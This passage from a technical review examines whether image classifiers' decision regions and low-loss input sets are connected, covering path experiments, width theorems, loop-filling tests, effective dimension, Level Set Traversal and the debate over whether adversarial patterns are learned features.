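Vrabel and colleagues say their ResNet18 path confirms the theory, but the experiment does not meet the conjecture's conditions. The conjecture concerns inputs chosen independently of the weights, whereas the optimiser found both endpoints by following gradients through those weights.

The endpoints are also extremely rare. Suppose the ten logits of a random network on a random input behave like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a loss of 0.001, the class's logit must exceed the average of the other nine by at least 9.1, which happens for fewer than one input in 10¹⁷. In the independent model, a giant cluster at this input size requires a density of at least 0.00016, so the model predicts that class-optimal cubes will be isolated. The path therefore suggests that class-optimal inputs in a random network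 connect for some reason that the independent model leaves out. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because the conjecture exempts a set of rare labels.

Paths may exist in untrained networks because raising an input's contrast can lower its loss. Some networks have no bias terms (constants added to the signals) and use only ReLU units, which replace negative signals with zero and pass on positive ones unchanged. In such a network, doubling every input value doubles every logit, so it also doubles the class's lead over the other classes. Suppose a path joins two class-optimal inputs and the class has the highest logit everywhere along it, even if only narrowly. A second path can then raise the contrast of the first input, follow an equally magnified copy of the original path, and lower the contrast to reach the second input. With enough magnification, the loss stays low along the whole second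 path.

In a network of this kind, a low-loss path therefore connects any two class-optimal inputs in the same piece of the decision region, regardless of dimension. An untrained ResNet18 comes close to meeting the conditions if its normalisation layers do not adjust to each input. The path may take pixel values far outside their valid range, which the definitions used by Vrabel and colleagues allow. Repeating the experiment with a limit on pixel values would show how much the connection depends on contrast.

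### Why paths in trained networks are nearly straight

Even if percolation explains why a path exists, it doesn't explain the path's shape. A chain of matching cubes could wander through the whole input space, but in trained networks a small detour from the straight line is often enough. Vrabel and colleagues separately hypothesise that this is due to implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to favour simple functions even when the objective doesn't require it. They propose that one way a function can be simple is by not changing its output between similar inputs.

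One of several possible mechanisms draws on a 2021 result by Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, which limits the second derivative of a trained network's output with respect to its input. Such a limit would keep barriers low. If the second derivative of the class's lead along a line of length D never exceeds C in size, the lead can dip below a straight-line interpolation between its endpoint values by at most CD²/8. It is not known whether the limit is tight enough to matter for photographs, which lie far apart.

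Another mechanism comes from the theory of extremely wide networks, whose predictions behave like weighted averages of the training labels, with more weight on similar training images. A blend of two images is probably closer to those two than to any other, so it should receive their label. This is plausible for unrelated images. If three images are vectors of length r at right angles to one another, the midpoint of the first two is 0.71r from each of them and 1.22r from the third. The researchers also suggest that the output for a blend may be close to the sum of the outputs for the two faded images that form it. They describe all these ideas as speculative and have tested none of them.

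A small detour can also result from a network's high sensitivity to pixel changes. The more sensitive the network is, the less an image has to change to recover a lost lead. If the lead at the top of the barrier is 10 units too low, doubling the network's gradient halves the change needed, as long as the network responds roughly linearly. The faint pattern that joined the two jackfruit photographs could therefore reflect high sensitivity, which is nearly the opposite of a preference for stable outputs.

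The two explanations make different predictions about the straight line between the endpoints. Under the simplicity hypothesis, the class's lead should dip less along this line as training proceeds, relative to its value at the endpoints. Doubling all the logits does not change this relative dip, so it would be a better measure of straightness than the height of the loss barrier or the size of the detour.

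## What do paths show about the shape of decision regions?

A path proves only that its two endpoints are connected, and a failed search for a path does not prove that two inputs are disconnected. However, if the pairs are a random sample, finding paths for many of them limits how much of a decision region could lie in a separate piece.

If a share q of all same-label pairs have no path between them, the probability that n random pairs all connect is at most (1 − q)^n. This falls below 5 per cent once q exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is therefore the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on q. For the 25 pairs that Gu and Borovykh connected, the bound is about 11 per cent.

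If the region has two pieces, containing shares s and 1 − s of the inputs, a random pair has one input in each piece with probability 2s(1 − s). An upper bound of 11 per cent on this probability still allows a second piece with about 6 per cent of the inputs. After 1,000 successful pairs, the bound would be 0.3 per cent, and the second piece could hold about 0.15 per cent.

These shares apply only to the kind of input the researchers sampled, usually photographs. They do not rule out pieces that contain no inputs of that kind.

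Most studies of connectivity check only the predicted label, so their results describe decision regions and may not hold for the smaller class-optimal set. The low-loss paths that Vrabel and colleagues found do concern that set, while Fort and colleagues measured sets on which a class has a probability of at least 50 per cent.

### Nearly straight paths between photographs

Fawzi and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show by experiment that the decision regions of deep networks are connected. They used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. Their procedure starts with the straight line between two images. If the midpoint has the wrong label, the procedure makes the smallest change to it that restores the right one. It then does the same for each half of the path, until every sampled point has the right label.

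They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

- two validation photographs with the same predicted label;
- a photograph and an adversarial example that the network assigns to the same class;
- a photograph and an image of random noise, changed until the network gives it the photograph's label.

The procedure found a nearly straight path for each of the 3,000 pairs. As published, it has no rule for giving up, so finding a path for every pair means that it finished every time.

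The 1,000 pairs of photographs are spread over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about one pair per class, so the bound of 0.3 per cent applies to all the classes pooled. If six classes were each split in half, a sample of this size would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing no pair with one photograph in each half.

The paths are also weaker evidence about the class-optimal set. The smallest change that restores a label moves an image just across the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are almost tied and the loss is about ln 2 or higher. The path therefore almost certainly leaves the class-optimal set for δ = 0.001 wherever the procedure had to move a midpoint. The bypass procedure avoids this by continuing to optimise until the loss is low.

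Fawzi and colleagues also mixed several photographs from the same region in random proportions. Mixtures of two stayed in the region about 80 per cent of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually fell outside. A convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, would contain all these mixtures, so the regions appear to be connected but not convex. Mixing also reduces contrast, which may explain part of the decline. If photographs vary independently around an average photograph, an equal mixture of two keeps 71 per cent of the typical deviation from that average, and an equal mixture of five keeps 45 per cent.

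Measurements of curvature suggest why the paths are nearly straight. In two small CIFAR-10 networks, the decision boundary near photographs is almost flat in most directions and curves strongly in only a few, which different photographs share. The researchers collected 200 of these curved directions and measured what share of an image change's length lay in the space they span. The share was about 10 per cent for the difference between two photographs, 25 per cent for random noise, and 60 to 64 per cent for adversarial changes. Fading one photograph into another therefore mostly moves the image in directions to which these networks are insensitive.

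*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* makes a stronger claim about its "ship" region, where chains of straight lines connected every pair of photographs. It describes the region as star-shaped, which would mean that straight lines from some central point reach every other point without leaving the region. The chains do not establish this, because chains can also connect every pair of points in a horseshoe, where no point has a direct line to all the others.

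The preprint *Neural Expansion* compares straight lines between images in trained and untrained versions of three small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the trained networks, the label stayed the same along 89 to 96 per cent of the lines from training images to test images of the predicted class, compared with 32 to 47 per cent in the untrained versions. A second test took 100 lines along which the label had stayed the same in each of two networks, and moved away from them at right angles in random directions. The median distance at which the label changed was 1.39 times the length of the line in one network and 1.01 times in the other. Distances in random directions are a poor guide to the distance in the worst direction, so adversarial examples could still lie close to the lines.

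The preprint also proposes that such lines explain why networks generalise. This is less convincing, because misclassified test images also lay on stable lines from training images of the wrongly predicted class. Even networks trained on random labels had such lines, though at a much lower rate of 17 to 24 per cent. The lines therefore show how far a region extends, but a region can extend just as far over images outside the class.

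### When a network's width forces its regions to connect

A network's design alone can guarantee connected decision regions. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is in one piece if three conditions hold:

1. The first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it. With d inputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, this means d ≥ n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ …
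2. Each activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its output can take any real value. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative signals instead of replacing them with zero, meets this condition. Ordinary ReLU does not.
3. The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, so its output can vary in as many independent directions as the layer has units.

A second theorem, for networks with only one hidden layer, does not require the activation function to take every real value, so it also covers sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

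The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the activations for which class c wins satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is in one piece. Reversing the activation function keeps the set in one piece because the inverse is continuous. Reversing the weights replaces each point with a flat set of possible inputs. These flat sets are parallel, and together they again form one piece. Repeating both steps for each layer leads back to the input image.

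The theorem is about decision regions, but the same proof covers the class-optimal set. The loss is a convex function of the last hidden layer's activations, so the activations with a loss of at most δ also form a convex set, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Under the theorem's conditions, a low-loss path therefore joins any two class-optimal inputs, provided that pixels can take any real value.

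Nguyen and colleagues showed by counterexample that decision regions can be disconnected when a condition fails. Their examples, which take only two input values, are a network that narrows to one unit and then widens, a network with a low-rank weight matrix, and a ReLU network that meets the other two conditions. They also trained networks with one hidden layer to separate points in a plane. With two hidden units, the regions had to be connected, but with three, the network learned a disconnected region.

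Most path experiments use networks that do not meet the theorem's conditions. ResNet50 uses ReLU, and one of its early layers is more than five times as wide as its input. The first hidden layer of the MLP that Vrabel and colleagues tested is also wider than its input. The theorem therefore cannot explain why paths exist in these networks, and nothing in their design guarantees that all their decision regions are connected.

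Where the theorem does apply, the connections may be undesirable. Nguyen and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1 to make two classes, one with digits tilted by up to 5 degrees and the other with digits tilted by 15 to 20 degrees to either side. The second class is naturally in two parts, since rotating a digit from one side to the other takes it through the upright position. Their network, which had 784 inputs and 784 hidden units, fitted all the training images.

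The theorem implied that the region for tilted digits had to be connected. The researchers found a path from a digit tilted one way to a digit tilted the other way. It passed through an adversarial example, an upright digit they had changed slightly until the network classified it as tilted. The network predicted "tilted" with high confidence along the whole path, although many of the images looked upright. The researchers also found a similar path between two images of a 5 through an altered image of a 4.

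A path can therefore exist because a network was too narrow to keep two groups of inputs apart. The theorem also holds for random full-rank weight matrices, so connectivity in these networks is not evidence of learning. Nguyen and colleagues recommend making at least one layer wider than the input, which allows disconnected regions but does not ensure that training will produce them.

### Counting the pieces in a slice

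A region that is connected in the full input space can look disconnected in a slice. In the earlier two-variable example, the chosen class leads by 10 − 20 exp(−(x² + y²)), so it wins everywhere outside a disc of radius 0.83 around the origin. This region is connected in the plane, but its intersection with the line y = 0 has two separate pieces, one on each side of the disc.

Two points that connect within a slice also connect in the full space, but points that are separated in a slice may still connect through a path outside it. A slice can also miss some pieces of a decision region altogether. The number of pieces in a slice can therefore be larger or smaller than the number in the full space.

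In 2022, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues counted the decision regions in planes that each pass through three training images. A region is an area where the network predicts a single label. They used these counts to study double descent, in which test error rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows further. The number of regions rose and fell with the test error.

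Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) obtained the same result in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* with networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which had random labels. They averaged the counts over 500 planes, each passing through three images of the same class, and checked 2,500 points on every plane. Planes through the activations in hidden layers showed the same pattern, with fewer regions in deeper layers.

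*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts decision regions mainly along straight lines. Li and Xu's team trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For each network, they calculated the average number of regions on lines between random pairs of training images. The correlation between this average and the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on training images and the error on test images, was 0.98 within each type of network and 0.93 across all three combined.

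The correlation is lower in some other settings. Across nine architectures, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. It also depends on the stage of training, as results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 show:

| Epoch | Correlation across training settings | Average regions per line | Average generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not available | 1.13 | Not available |
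| 20 | −0.53 | 3.14 | 11.2 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 3.02 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 3.10 | 18.2 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 3.22 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 3.25 | 30.4 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 3.26 | 31.6 |

Between epochs 20 and 200, the gap nearly tripled, while the average count rose by only 4 per cent. The count therefore distinguishes fully trained networks with different settings, but hardly tracks the gap as a network trains.

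The differences in the count are also small. If a network classifies its training images correctly, a line between two images from different classes must cross at least two regions. With ten equally common classes, nine in ten random pairs are from different classes, so the average can't fall below about 1.9. At the end of training, lines crossed on average only about 1.4 more regions than this minimum. An untrained network tends to assign nearly every image to the same class, so the low count at epoch 0 isn't evidence of well-formed regions.

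Learning rate may account for some of the correlation. Li and colleagues found that higher learning rates produce fewer regions, and higher learning rates often improve generalisation too. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that the average number of regions is at most proportional to N/(r²η), where N is the number of training images, r is a lower limit on the size of an image vector and η is the learning rate. The proof assumes that the sharpest curvature of the training loss settles at a value proportional to 1/η.

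A benchmark that Mouton and colleagues used is a stricter test because it measures how much information a quantity gives about the generalisation gap when the training settings are held fixed. On its four test tasks, the region count averaged 17.0, compared with 27.3 for the best method they knew of. They raised the score to 25.9 by instead measuring the area of the plane covered by classes other than that of the three images, so the size of these intrusions seems to matter more than the number of regions.

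Neither study shows how many pieces a decision region has in the full space. A line with three regions may pass through a barrier that a small detour would avoid, as happened with the two jackfruit photographs.

### Loops and holes

A connected region can still have a hole. In the two-variable example, one path from A = (−2, 0) to C = (2, 0) bends through (0, 2), and another can bend through (0, −2). Together they form a loop around the hill of high loss. The loop cannot shrink to a point within the plane without crossing the hill.

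A region is simply connected if it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A loop can shrink this way exactly when a surface can be stretched across it while staying inside the region. In such a region, any path between two inputs can slide continuously into any other path between them.

A third variable can remove the obstacle. Suppose the lead is

g(x, y, z) = 10 − 20 exp(−(x² + y² + z²))

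The hill is now a ball of high loss around the origin, and a surface can pass over it. For example, straight lines from every point of the loop to (0, 0, 2) form the four sloping faces of a pyramid. The points on these faces closest to the origin are 1.15 away, where the class still leads by 4.7. The faces therefore lie entirely in the decision region and fill the loop.

However, the loss at those closest points is 0.009, nine times δ. To fill the loop within the class-optimal set, the surface has to stay farther from the ball. With the top of the pyramid at (0, 0, 6), the loss is at most 0.0009 everywhere on the surface, which is below δ. So a surface that fills a loop in the decision region can lie partly outside the class-optimal set, even when another surface fills the same loop and stays inside it.

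The third variable helps only if the network's output depends on it. If the lead remains 10 − 20 exp(−(x² + y²)), the hill becomes an infinite column along the z-axis, and every surface spanning the loop must cross it. Adding thousands more variables that don't affect the lead doesn't remove this obstacle, so high dimension alone does not rule out holes. Swaminathan and Akgün make the general point that removing a flat set with two dimensions fewer than the whole space leaves a connected space in which some loops cannot shrink to a point.

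### Filling loops between photographs

Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether loops in real decision regions can be filled. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take four photographs that the network assigns to the same class and join them in a ring, using the path procedure of Fawzi and colleagues. The ring stays fixed from then on.
2. Start with a single four-sided patch, made by blending the four photographs.
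3. Check the predicted labels on a grid of points across the patch, and accept the patch if they are all right.
4. Otherwise, split the patch into four smaller ones. If a new corner inside the ring has the wrong label, change it slightly until the network gives it the right one, much as an adversarial attack would.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each new patch, up to 14 levels of splitting. If all four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of one another, accept the patch without checking its interior. One grey level is the distance between two images that differ by one step of an 8-bit file at every colour value.
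6. Count the loop as filled only if the procedure has accepted every patch by one of these two tests, with none left over at level 14.

On each of six ImageNet networks, the researchers tested 1,000 loops, one for each predicted class. They filled all 6,000, and no loop needed more than ten levels of splitting. Some networks needed much more splitting than others. The procedure accepted the first patch unsplit for 6.5 per cent of loops on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 41.5 per cent on Swin-T, a vision transformer. The average number of final patches was about 24,000 on DenseNet-121 and 4,500 on Swin-T.

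They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100:

| Classifier | Loops tested | Loops filled |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained ImageNet networks | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Two trained CIFAR-100 networks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two untrained CIFAR-100 networks, adjusted | 1,520 | 877 |

The adjustment was necessary because one of the untrained networks gave all 10,000 test images the same label. The researchers subtracted each logit's average over the test images so that more classes could have the highest logit. This is equivalent to changing the constants added in the last layer. The weights remain random, but the decision regions differ from those of an ordinary untrained network.

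On the trained networks, an average of 82 per cent of the sampled points on the first patch already had the right label, compared with 7 per cent on the adjusted networks. The remaining 643 loops on the adjusted networks reached the limit of 14 levels. These loops may go around real holes, or the procedure may have needed more levels. Loops on the trained networks were much easier to fill, but some of the difference may come from the adjustment or from the choice of photographs.

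A perfect score means little unless the procedure can fail, so Swaminathan and Akgün tested it on an artificial classifier with 3,072 inputs and a known hole. The classifier's region is a ring in two of the inputs, and the other 3,070 have no effect, so the hole resembles the endless pole in the example above. The procedure correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was 0.5, 1, 4 or 12 grey levels, but it missed the hole and counted the loop as filled when the radius was 0.25 or less. A loop that did not go around the hole passed at once in every case.

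Holes in a trained network could be equally narrow, and the procedure doesn't check inside the smallest patches. In a denser check of two finished surfaces, 6 of 8,450 sampled points had the wrong label, all in patches that the procedure had accepted because they were small. A slightly different surface might avoid these points, or they might belong to a region that no surface can avoid. A finer threshold would reveal smaller holes but take much more computation. Reducing it from one grey level to an eighth of a level multiplied the average number of patches by 36 in a set of 112 loops.

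The choice of loops is a more serious limit, because a hole affects the result only if the loop goes around it. In the two-variable example, a small loop to the right of the hill can be filled immediately, even though the region has a hole. Swaminathan and Akgün took the first four suitable photographs for each class, and the paths between them are usually close to straight, so their loops may not go near any holes. Loops that pass through synthetic images or adversarial examples would cover more of the region.

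The surfaces may also include points outside the valid pixel range, and the procedure checks only the predicted label. The results therefore concern decision regions in the full input space. A test of the class-optimal set would start with a ring of low-loss paths and adjust the surface until the loss was at most δ everywhere on it.

### How far the high-confidence sets extend

Fort and colleagues asked how large these sets are, not whether they are connected. To measure the effective dimension for a class, they start from a training image X₀ of another class and choose d random directions. An optimiser then lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target class, but it can move the image only along those directions:

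x = X₀ + θ₁m₁ + θ₂m₂ + … + θ_d m_d

Here the m's are the directions and the θ's are the numbers the optimiser adjusts. The researchers repeat this ten times for each value of d, with new directions and starting images, and estimate d*, the value of d at which the class probability reaches 50 per cent. The effective dimension is D − d*, where D is the number of input values.

The formula comes from how flat sets intersect. In three dimensions, a line and a plane usually meet because their dimensions add up to three, but two lines usually don't. If random slices of dimension d* reliably meet a set, the set behaves as if it had at least D − d* dimensions. Fort and colleagues extend this to curved sets with a theorem about how widely a set spreads across the directions seen from X₀. A successful search is reliable evidence that a slice meets the set, but the optimiser may miss an image that exists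 in the slice, so the true effective dimension can be higher than the estimate.

A linear classifier would have an even higher effective dimension than the trained CIFAR-10 network, for which the estimate given earlier was more than 3,000 out of 3,072. In a linear classifier with ten classes, the difference between the chosen class's score and each of the other nine scores is a linear function of the image. Nine random directions are normally enough to set all nine differences to any desired values, so the effective dimension is at least 3,063. The trained network's high-confidence sets are therefore somewhat harder to reach than those of a linear classifier.

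The effective dimension was higher for wider networks, networks trained on more images, and networks that coped better with noise and other image distortions. Training on random labels lowered it. During training, it first fell, then rose towards the end. In general, networks that performed better had larger sets, which fits the finding that these networks have fewer regions along straight lines.

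Ensembles are the exception. Averaging the predictions of several networks improves accuracy but lowers the effective dimension, so a larger high-confidence set is not always a sign of a better classifier. Fort and colleagues explain the drop with a simple model in which each network's high-confidence set has its own random orientation. The ensemble is then confident mainly where the sets intersect, and the number of missing dimensions grows in proportion to the number of networks. The model fits small ensembles well.

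A large set does not have to be connected either. Suppose a classifier assigns a class whenever the first input value is above 1 or below −1. The region for that class is in two separate pieces, but almost every line through the input space reaches both. Even low-dimensional random slices would therefore almost always intersect the region, and its effective dimension would be close to the maximum.

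Fort and colleagues hypothesise that more training images allow a network to join previously separate pieces of a decision region, which would help explain why the effective dimension rises with the size of the training set. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of 250 to 50,000 images but did not search these networks for paths. Running the bypass procedure on them, with the same pairs of images and the same δ, would show whether pairs connect more often, or with fewer bends, as the training set grows.

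## Do connected inputs share learned features?

Two class-optimal inputs share a learned feature if the network relies on the same pattern in both to predict the class. A low-loss path between the inputs does not establish that they share a feature, because such paths also exist in untrained networks, which have no learned features. A low barrier on the straight line between them does not establish it either, and a network with only two features provides a counterexample.

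### Two features and two ways to combine them

Suppose a two-class network measures two patterns in an image, with strengths a and b between 0 and 1. For the class "golf ball", a could be the strength of a dimpled texture and b the amount of mown grass. The input (1, 0) has only the dimples, and (0, 1) has only the grass. Assume that blending two images blends their pattern strengths in the same proportion.

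If either pattern is enough for the class, the logit lead could be

g(a, b) = 20 max(a, b) − 10

Both inputs then have a lead of 10 and a loss of about 0.00005. Halfway along the straight line between them, both strengths are 0.5, the lead is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the grass before removing the dimples avoids this barrier, because the path runs through (1, 1) and the loss stays at 0.00005 throughout. The bypass procedure could find this path, since the direction from the line's midpoint to (1, 1) is perpendicular to the line.

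If the contributions of the two patterns add up instead, the lead could be

g(a, b) = 20(a + b) − 10

On the straight line, a + b is always 1, so the lead stays at 10 and there is no barrier. In both networks, the inputs at the two ends share no features.

Two images can share a feature even when the barrier between them is high. Suppose another network measures only the strength s of a striped pattern, regardless of where the bands fall, and has a lead of 20s − 10. Take two images with full-strength stripes, placed so that the dark bands of one match the light bands of the other. Both contain the network's only feature, but the stripes cancel out halfway between the images, where the loss is about 10. Sliding the stripes gradually sideways would connect the two images without lowering the network's confidence.

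The barrier does give some information about how the network combines patterns, since it is higher the more the network treats them as alternatives. For example, with a lead of 20√(a² + b²) − 10, which lies between the two rules above, the loss at the midpoint of the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 0.016. But interpreting a barrier this way requires already knowing which patterns the two images contain.

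The additive rule may roughly hold between photographs. Vrabel and colleagues speculate that a network's output for a blend is roughly the sum of its outputs for the two faded images. If so, two photographs can connect along an almost straight line even if the network recognises each by a different pattern.

They also cite work in weight space by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, who associated linear connections between networks with shared mechanisms, such as relying on the object or on the background. The analogy with images is weak because a path between images involves only one network, so the mechanism is the same by definition, though the patterns that activate it can change.

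### Images of other classes at unchanged confidence

In real classifiers, two connected images can look like entirely different things. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* introduces a method called Level Set Traversal, which changes a source photograph until it looks like a target photograph from another class, while the network's confidence in the source class hardly drops. To turn a goose into a Scottish terrier, the method works as follows:

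1. Compute the difference between the terrier photograph and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for "goose", and remove from the difference the part that runs along this gradient.
3. Move the image a fraction of the way along what remains. For a small enough step, this barely changes the loss.
4. Add a small, capped correction that lowers the loss, because the set of images with equal confidence is curved and step 3 drifts away from it.
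5. Repeat, and stop if the confidence in "goose" falls by more than a set amount.

Step 2 removes only one direction out of 150,528 for an ordinary ImageNet input, so nearly all of the difference usually remains. The experiments covered about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets each, on both ordinary networks and networks with adversarial training, which replaces the training images with versions altered to raise the loss. DeiT-S in the table is a vision transformer.

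| Network | Difference between final image and target | Confidence in the source photograph | Average on straight lines from source to final image | Average over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

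The difference is the root mean square over all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.008 is about two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file, so the final image is almost indistinguishable from the terrier photograph. Each triangle has the source photograph at one corner and two final images made from it at the other two.

The researchers describe the structure as star-like because the straight lines all start at the source photograph. A goose-labelled terrier and a goose-labelled meat cleaver therefore connect through the goose photograph. On the ordinary ResNet-50, much of the area between the star's arms lies outside the high-confidence region. The arms may not lie in the class-optimal set either, because a confidence of 0.96 corresponds to a loss of 0.04, 40 times δ = 0.001.

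In the same work, the researchers tested ordinary targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs. On the line from an attacked image to a photograph of the target class, the median confidence fell almost to zero. Both an ordinary attack and Level Set Traversal can produce an image that looks like a terrier but that the network confidently classifies as a goose, but only the Level Set Traversal image connects to a goose photograph in a straight line. The visible content is the same in both images, so the drop in confidence must depend on the faint patterns. Level Set Traversal also has the advantage of starting from the photograph at the other end of the line, which an ordinary attack does not use.

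The work builds on *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), in which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued that networks ignore many changes that matter for the task. They built an invertible classifier, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can recover the pixels from that list. The first 1,000 numbers are the ImageNet logits, and the rest do not affect the prediction.

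Jacobsen and his team took the logits from one photograph and all the network's other outputs from a second, then ran the invertible network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet18, with an error of 29.5 per cent compared with 30.4 per cent. On ResNet152, which is not invertible, they got about the same result by using gradient descent to match the logits.

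The invertible design also guarantees that a low-loss path joins any two class-optimal inputs, provided that pixels can take any real value. If one holds the logits fixed and gradually changes the remaining numbers, which can take any value, running the network backwards gives a continuous series of images with constant logits. If the two inputs have different logits, changing the logits in a straight line from one set to the other keeps the loss low, because the loss is a convex function of the logits. Such paths exist whatever the network's weights, so their existence is not evidence about its features.

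Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the invariance to the cross-entropy loss, because it doesn't push the network to use every feature of a class. If the dimples are enough to identify a golf ball in every training image, also using the ball's roundness does little to lower the loss.

But the goose-labelled terrier is also an adversarial example, which consists of a terrier photograph and a faint pattern. The network presumably recognises the terrier without the pattern, so the image does not show that the network ignores dogs. As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, when the size of a change is unlimited, the same image can count as a failure of either insensitivity or oversensitivity. This image suggests that the network is insensitive to the large change from the goose photograph and oversensitive to the tiny change from the terrier photograph. If the faint pattern contains something the network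 has learned about geese, the image does share a feature with the goose photograph, though not one that people can see.

### Can a faint pattern be a learned feature?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it can. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a small change to the image can make it indicate the wrong class.

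To test whether adversarial patterns contain such features, the researchers trained new networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a training image and pick another class as its target.
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary trained network predicts the target class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

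| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every image of a dog, for example, has the same wrong label, so a model that learned from the visible dog would give wrong answers on the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still more than four times chance, so the faint patterns must contain information that also helps classify real images.

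Of the two synthetic golf balls that connect on GoogLeNet, the noise-like one may therefore contain patterns that the network uses on photographs, and the partly recognisable one may contain the same patterns beneath its visible shapes. People see nothing in common between the two images, but this is poor evidence that the images share no features the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

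The journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, along with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators replicated the mislabelling experiment, and that no attempt at replication failed. The comments mainly dispute what the result means.

The attack may also add faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy reached with random target classes. He found no evidence of this effect when the original class determined the target. Eric Wallace showed that a new network can also learn the task from another network's mistakes, or from that network's predictions on unrelated images. So labels that look wrong can pass on what a network has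 learned even without an added adversarial pattern.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that contain no such features. His attack lowers both the loss for the wrong class on one ResNet18 and the average loss for the right class on ten others, so that the image fools the first network but not the rest. The attack succeeded on the first network 98.6 per cent of the time, but its images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran also repeated the mislabelling experiment with fixed targets. Training on images from ordinary attacks gave 23.7 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and training on images from his attack gave 2.5 per cent.

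An adversarial pattern can therefore be a quirk of one network, with no counterpart in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with features people recognise.

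### How large a change has to be

More recently, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often attacks exploit quirks and how often they exploit features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and averaged the copies' predictions. For each successful attack, they calculated

score = (change in the copies' predictions) / (average difference in their predictions for real images of the two classes)

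where both quantities are Jensen–Shannon distances, which measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the copies hardly react to the attack, so it probably exploits a quirk of the original network. A score of 1 means that they see as large a difference as between two real images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10 for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights around which the loss stays low.

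| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On the ordinary network, the smallest attacks mostly exploit quirks, but attacks of size 8/255 almost always use patterns that the other copies also respond to. The method assumes that networks trained from different random weights learn similar features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for every architecture and dataset, and that quirks and features probably lie on a continuous scale.

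At its strongest point, the faint pattern that joined the two jackfruit photographs was about 3/255 to 13/255, if the brightest pixel in the original image was white. That falls in the range where the shares change most. The comparison is only suggestive, because the network, dataset and purpose of the change all differ, but it means the pattern could be either a quirk of GoogLeNet or a learned feature of jackfruit.

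One could test this by adding the pattern to the same blend of photographs and measuring the loss for "jackfruit" in separately trained copies of GoogLeNet. If the loss also falls in the copies, the pattern probably contains something that networks generally learn about jackfruit.

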